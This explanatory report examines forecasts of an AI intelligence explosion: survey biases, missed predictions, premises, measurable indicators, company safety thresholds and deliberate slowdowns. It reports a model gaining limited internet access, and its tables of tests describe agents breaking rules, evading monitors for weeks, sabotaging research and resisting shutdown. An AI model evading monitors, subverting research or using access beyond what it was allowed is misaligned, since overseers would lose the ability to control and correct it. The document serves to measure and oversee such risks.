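The format of a question can matter even more when the event has never happened. After the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked college graduates about the risk of human extinction by 2100. One group, asked for a percentage, gave a median of 5%. Another group answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples of very unlikely events, and its median was 1 in 15 million. Experts have presumably thought more about the subject, but nobody can check an estimate of the risk of human extinction against past cases.

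Survey results also depend heavily on who answers. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers from the AI safety community answered a survey before a summit on existential risk. Their median estimates were a 25% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 and a 50% chance of AGI by 2033. People who expect a catastrophe are more likely to choose a career in preventing one, so surveys of AI safety specialists tend to find a lot of concern. Researchers who consider the subject silly, meanwhile, seldom answer long surveys about it.

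Financial interests can explain why an expert makes a claim loudly, but they can't show that the claim is wrong. Their influence is also hard to judge. Anthropic's staff own shares in a company whose value depends on rapid progress, which is a reason to discount their optimism about dates. But a warning that their product might kill everyone attracts regulators as well as investors. Christiano sits on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, yet he says that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to make the risk acceptable (Gibbs, 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*). LeCun and Huang, who are both sceptical, also have money at stake.

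When a forecast was made may be the largest factor in the disagreement over dates. In the spring 2026 survey, the median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. If extrapolations from METR's data are right, the best models passed eight hours by September 2026. The experts also predicted that the longest tasks AI could complete with 80% success at the end of 2026 would be 3.4 hours long, but Claude Mythos Preview reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

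Forecasters had underestimated AI progress before. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that AI would solve 33% of a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 did so soon after the survey ended, though this meant solving only five of 15 problems. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and AI experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached that level in the summer of 2025.

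Even people inside the AI companies have underestimated the pace of progress. In the 2025 interviews, one company researcher wanted to see AI complete tasks that take a person 40 hours, and guessed that this was five doublings away. The researcher assumed a doubling every four months, which would have taken 20 months, until spring 2027, but AI got there in about a year.

Nearly all of these errors were predictions that progress would come later than it did, which is a good reason to treat the panel's dates for AGI as too late. The errors are a weaker reason to move those dates all the way to 2030, because the questions experts got wrong were mostly about benchmarks, while the AGI question covers every kind of office work. They are also very little evidence about the danger, because a forecaster can be five years out on programming and still be right that people will keep control.

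Forecasters' views have changed less than AI benchmark scores. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered the same question about AI's impact by 2040 in both mid-2025 and spring 2026, 74% stayed within one point of their earlier answer on a ten-point scale. The average answer rose in both groups, more so among superforecasters. Both rounds of answers came before METR's assessment of Anthropic and AI's biggest mathematical results.

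### Which premise each camp rejects

The camps differ more clearly in their premises than in the dates they predict. A blank cell in the table means the person has taken no clear position. "Panel median" means the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 surveys.

| Who | 1. AI will soon do AI research | 2. Progress will keep accelerating | 3. By about 2030 | 4. It could escape control |
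|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Chan and colleagues | Mostly accept | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Panel median | | | Doubts | Unlikely, but not negligible |
| Thorstad | | Rejects | | |
| LeCun | Rejects for language models | | Rejects | Rejects |
| Marcus | Rejects for language models alone | | Rejects | Partly accepts |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Doubt full automation | Doubt | Doubt | Think control is achievable |

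People disagree less about Premise 1 than they used to, because the automation of coding and experiments is now visible inside the companies. Those who take self-improvement seriously now disagree mainly about Premise 2. In the interviews, academics and company researchers often agreed that AI would do much of the research but disagreed about whether a lack of compute or good ideas would then hold it back.

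People who agree about nearly everything else disagree about Premise 4. Altman expects fully automated AI research and is building it, while Christiano, who sits on the board of the same organisation's nonprofit, thinks companies should stop improving their algorithms for now. Marcus and LeCun agree that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, but Marcus wants much stricter regulation and LeCun thinks the existential fears are nonsense. When a person expects superintelligence to arrive is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous they think it will be.

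## What evidence would confirm or refute the forecasts

People who disagree about an intelligence explosion also expect different things in the next few years, so much of the argument can be tested before 2030. The tables give tests for premises 1, 2 and 4. Premise 3, about the date, holds if premises 1 and 2 come true by about 2030.

| Premise | What to measure | Who can measure it | Ambiguous result |
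|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI will soon do AI research | Share of research that AI completes with only high-level supervision | AI companies, outside auditors | AI does everything except choose the problems |
| 2. Progress will keep accelerating | Growth in algorithmic efficiency, compared with growth in research labour and compute | AI companies, and outsiders roughly | Progress speeds up, but so does the growth of experimental compute |
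| 4. AI could escape control | How often agents break rules per task, and how often monitors catch them | AI companies, government institutes, METR | Reports of incidents rise while detection improves |

| Premise | By the end of | Someone who expects an explosion by 2030 | A sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2027 | AI does most of the research with little supervision | AI's share levels off below half |
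| 1 | 2028 | AI completes projects that take people months | People still have to direct long projects |
| 1 | 2030 | AI research goes on without people | People choose the problems and decide what to train |
| 2 | 2027 | Progress is at least three times as fast as in 2024 and 2025 | It is about twice as fast, or slower |
| 2 | 2028 | It speeds up even where compute grows slowly | It speeds up only where compute does |
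| 2 | 2030 | A year's progress at the old pace takes weeks | The pace has levelled off |
| 4 | 2027 | Monitors miss more of what agents do | Monitors keep up |
| 4 | 2028 | Some agents evade control for weeks | Incidents are brief and people can undo them |
| 4 | 2030 | People can't shut down some systems | People can shut down any system |

The exact cut-offs are arbitrary, and the order of events matters more because an explosion by 2030 leaves little time for delays. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and automates nearly all of it by the end of that year. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which AI can do months-long research projects by mid-2028. On their estimates of r, progress becomes ten times as fast about a year and a half after full automation. If AI still can't finish a months-long project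 at the end of 2028, an explosion by 2030 will look unlikely.

Premise 4 is harder to test, because the clearest confirmation would come too late to be useful and survival is only weak evidence against it. Suppose someone considers two estimates of the chance of a catastrophe by the end of 2030 equally likely to be right, Jurkovic's 50% and another of 1%. If nobody slows AI down and no catastrophe happens by then, they should still give the 50% estimate about a one in three chance of being right (0.5/(0.5 + 0.99)).

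### Fourteen indicators

AI companies could track most of this themselves. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 indicators:

- **Experiments:** AI's scores on research tasks; comparisons of people, AI and mixed teams on the same tasks; how often a company's monitors catch an AI that has been told to sabotage research; tests for misalignment; and the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given score.
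- **Surveys:** how much staff think AI helps them, and what part it plays in high-stakes decisions.
- **Records of daily work:** how researchers spend their time, how often AI's work turns out to be defective, and how often AI tries to subvert real research.
- **Facts about the company:** the number of researchers and how much their performance varies, what the company uses its compute for, compute's share of research spending, and which actions AI may take without human approval.

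Comparing AI working alone with people working with AI is one of the best tests of premise 1. If AI alone does better, people no longer add anything to that task. Narayanan's view that AI makes its users more capable implies that mixed teams will stay ahead. But these trials are expensive, and their results depend on how skilled the people are and how they are allowed to work with the AI.

Staff numbers are much easier to collect, and outsiders can estimate them, but they are also easy to misread. A falling headcount would suggest automation, but a growing one wouldn't rule it out, because a company might hire more people if each of them can direct a hundred agents. Compute's share of spending is also ambiguous, since it would rise if AI replaced researchers or if chips became more expensive.

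The list of permitted actions may be the most underrated indicator. It takes little effort to compile, and it shows what a company trusts its AI to do, regardless of what its staff say in surveys. Chan, Padarath and colleagues advise reading the indicators together. For example, if AI takes part in more high-stakes decisions while more of its work turns out to be defective, the combination is more worrying than either change alone.

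A count of incidents means little without the number of tasks and the rate of detection. Suppose agents do three times as many tasks as last year, and monitors catch 90% of incidents instead of 50%. There will be 5.4 times as many reported incidents even if the agents behave as before.

Publishing some indicators would help a company's competitors or embarrass the company. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that companies report these confidentially to governments, which could publish industry-wide totals. They consider subversion incidents and compute use good candidates for confidential reporting.

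### What companies could publish

Cunningham and colleagues want figures that would show whether the self-improvement loop can sustain itself. The biggest unknowns are how fast algorithmic efficiency grows inside AI companies, how they divide their research spending, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Outsiders have little reliable information on the training compute of models released since 2024, and almost none on how much companies spend running AI for their own research.

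That last figure could determine whether r is above or below the threshold. To estimate r, Cunningham and colleagues weight the growth of each research input by its share of spending. In an invented example, a company's efficiency triples every year, while its staff doubles, its experimental compute triples and the compute it uses to run AI researchers grows tenfold. If it spends equally on all three inputs, research effort grows about 3.9-fold a year and r is about 0.8. If AI researchers account for only 5% of spending and the rest is split equally between the other two, effort grows about 2.6-fold a year and r is about 1.1.

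They also ask for staff numbers that separate researchers from engineers, and for total research spending with an index of input prices. Without the index, it is hard to tell whether a company that doubled its spending bought twice as much research or paid higher salaries.

Companies have reason to keep these figures private, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment showed. Chan and colleagues therefore want policymakers to consider mandatory, standardised reports to governments and outside auditors. They say existing rules either don't properly cover how companies use AI internally or don't specify which indicators to report. Mowshowitz favours the journalist Kelsey Piper's more forceful proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

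### Experiments with compute, labour and data

Even complete company records can't show what would have happened with less compute. Labour and compute have grown together, which is one reason Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers from the same data. Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that researchers should vary the inputs deliberately, for instance by giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover.

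If teams with a tenth of the compute discovered almost as much, a shortage of chips would be unlikely to stop an explosion. If they discovered only slightly more than a tenth as much, adding AI researchers without adding chips would achieve little. A result in between could still rule out an explosion. Ho and Whitfill calculate that if compute accounts for two-thirds of research effort and stays fixed, every estimate of r falls to a third of its value. Their highest central estimate would drop from 1.89 to 0.63, which is too low for an explosion.

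Cunningham and colleagues would randomise both labour and compute. This would be expensive with human researchers, so they suggest using AI labour instead. An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

The survey would be easy to run, but doubling an input is too small a change to tell the theories apart. The table applies the earlier formula for research effort, weighting labour and compute equally. As before, σ measures how easily one can replace the other.

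| σ | Research effort with 2 times the labour | With 10 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 |
| 2.58 | 1.47 | 4.6 |

Managers cannot reliably distinguish 1.33 from 1.47. With ten times the labour, the differences are large enough to measure, and a company can easily arrange this if the labour is AI. The test would need to count useful discoveries, because the number of experiments would only show how active the agents had been.

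Ho and Whitfill also want to test how well methods that work in small training runs carry over to large ones. The better they carry over, the less of a bottleneck compute will be.

Ho and Whitfill's other main proposal is to measure how much of the progress credited to better software comes from better data. A laboratory could train models with an old and a new method, each on old and new data, and compare all four. If the new data explained most of the gain, Ho and Whitfill would think an intelligence explosion less likely.

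Only a few companies can afford to check the results of these experiments at the largest scale, and even an accurate measurement can be used in a bad model. One commenter on the post would rather study what prevents AI from automating real research tasks, such as its difficulty in learning on the job. That would test premise 1 better than the compute experiments, which mostly test premise 2.

### Company thresholds

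Several AI companies have set thresholds for automated research in their safety policies. Anthropic's is in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for dealing with catastrophic risks. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that there are two ways to meet this threshold. One is to have a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic says that Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released in November 2026, does not seem close to this.

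The other is the doubling of the pace of progress mentioned earlier. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must be likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Either a doubling that Anthropic has observed or one that it expects would count.

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had written that it did not consider Mythos 5.2 to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". As Zinner points out, both statements can be true, because the earlier one concerns a single model and the later one concerns the direction of the company's research.

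Allowing expectations to count makes sense for a safety rule, because by the time benchmark scores show that progress has doubled, the company has already done the research behind them. In an earlier version of the filing, Anthropic admitted that it had failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. But counting expectations makes the threshold a poor public test. Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them or when, so nobody outside the company can check whether the expectation was reasonable.

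The threshold may have been crossed months earlier. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed it by July 15, although Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. Cotra concluded from METR's November assessment that the threshold had already been crossed. The estimates are so close to two that a small change in method can change whether they fall above or below the threshold.

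Someone who doubts premise 2 could accept that progress has doubled, and that AI's share is substantial even on Tadepalli's lower estimate, but still dispute that greater acceleration is likely to follow. The announcement is therefore good evidence that AI has become very useful in research, but much weaker evidence that the loop can sustain itself.

A company can also change its own test. New versions of Anthropic's policy took effect on April 29, May 26 and July 8, 2026, and its August Risk Report lists a new threshold for automated research among the changes. According to Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic* (2026), the company warned investors in early November that it might rewrite the policy again. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects that any leading company that crosses a threshold in a seemingly harmless way will change the threshold or find another way to ignore the crossing.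 Some changes are reasonable, since old tests stop working. Webull reported that Anthropic had less confidence in its August assessment because scores on its most concrete tests of research tasks were reaching the maximum.

Outside reviewers make it harder for a company to judge itself too favorably. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. Independent reviewers should at least be able to publish such criticism, as METR did.

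Google DeepMind has separate thresholds for the automation and the acceleration of AI research. It reports that Gemini 4 Argon has reached neither. The forecasting service FutureSearch puts the chance of a reported crossing by late 2027 at about 30%. Google's definitions differ from Anthropic's, so this doesn't show how far Google is behind Anthropic.

A line could also depend on how a company sets up its research rather than on how fast it progresses. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson, of the nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology, asks how to tell routine AI development from true self-improvement, and which setups need stronger safeguards. The distinction matters because, as Narayanan objects, the term "recursive self-improvement" covers very different achievements. An auditor could check in an afternoon which decisions need a person's approval, whereas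 a change in the pace of progress takes months to measure. But a rule requiring approval is easy to evade if people approve whatever the AI proposes.

If a threshold is crossed, Anthropic plans to enter what it calls an "eyes on everything" state, in which it would record critical development work and use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems. It also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but says it can't commit to following them alone.

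### Growth and productivity

The economist William Nordhaus proposed a very different set of tests in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, first circulated in 2015. By "singularity" he meant a sharp, continuing acceleration of economic growth caused by computing and AI. In his model, this can happen if computers and software can easily replace labour, because the economy then depends less and less on the slowly growing workforce and more on capital that it can produce ever faster.

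If the economy were approaching a singularity, productivity growth should be speeding up, a growing share of income should go to the owners of capital, and computers and software should make up a growing share of that capital. Nordhaus checked these and other signs, mainly in American data, and concluded that a singularity was not near. Most of the tests were negative. Some shares were moving in the predicted direction, but so slowly that a singularity would be many decades away.

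Newer data have not clearly changed that result. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or less than half a percent a year. Managers may not notice small gains, and AI improved a great deal during 2026, but an economy close to Nordhaus's singularity should look very different.

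An intelligence explosion could still begin inside AI companies long before it appears in gross domestic product (GDP), because AI needs only narrow capabilities to build better AI. Even AI that is useful everywhere would start from a small base. If AI companies produced 0.1% of an economy's output and tripled it every year, they would add 0.2 percentage points to growth in the first year, 0.6 in the second and 1.8 in the third. For the first two years, anyone looking only at GDP could easily mistake this for an ordinary period of faster growth.

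GDP also leaves out much of what people gain from AI. Cunningham and colleagues cite experiments finding that chatbots are worth far more to their users than the companies that sell them earn. Building data centres also adds to GDP, even if the AI inside them disappoints.

Economic data could therefore support the forecasts more easily than refute them. If productivity in rich countries grew by 5% or more a year for several years, that would be strong evidence that AI had transformed the economy. Ordinary growth in 2028 would be very little evidence about whether an intelligence explosion had begun inside a company. Ordinary growth through the end of 2030 would be strong evidence against predictions that AI would by then do most office work, but weaker evidence against predictions that an intelligence explosion would begin in 2029.

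### Missed dates and deliberate slowdowns

A forecast can miss its date even if the reasoning behind it was sound, most likely because people decide to slow AI development. In the July 2026 open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the American government to back an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He opposes a general pause but proposes waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one, along with outside testing and government power to block risky training.

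Such a wait could slow AI development considerably. If each generation of AI takes three months, a company gets through eight generations in two years, but only about four with a 90-day wait between them. Ord's theorem implies that a fixed wait would also rule out a singularity in the mathematical sense. But companies might avoid the wait by making many small improvements, none of which counts as "much stronger".

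The pauses so far have been much shorter. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026), OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning in August. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes another, from September 20 to October 1, when the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after one of them gained limited internet access. Together the pauses lasted less than four weeks, and the first affected only part of the work, so they could not account for a forecast that missed by a year.

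Forecasters could keep "people slowed it down" from becoming an excuse for every failed forecast by saying in advance what would count as a slowdown, how likely they think it is and how long a delay it would cause. After the forecast date, they should allow only for slowdowns with a known beginning and end, and only for about as much delay as those could have caused. A shortage of money or electricity shouldn't count as a deliberate slowdown, because sceptics predicted it. A forecast that gave a date without any such condition is wrong if the date passes without the predicted event.

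During a slowdown or pause, companies could still run many of the tests, such as measuring r or randomising compute budgets. If the results showed that self-improvement fades without more chips, the reasoning behind the forecasts would be wrong, whether or not the predicted date had been missed. AI could also reach a forecast level on time without any self-sustaining loop, if human researchers found another method as productive as reasoning models.

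Precise forecasts are harder to explain away when they fail. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* restates a rather vague prediction by Anthropic so that events could prove it false, and describes what would have to happen first for it to come true. Its author put the chance of it coming true at about 6%, and wished that Anthropic had made intermediate predictions of its own.

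Cotra's forecasts for 2026 had that advantage. She published them on January 14 and based those for software engineering on METR's time horizons. In February, ten months before they were due, she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that they looked much too conservative.
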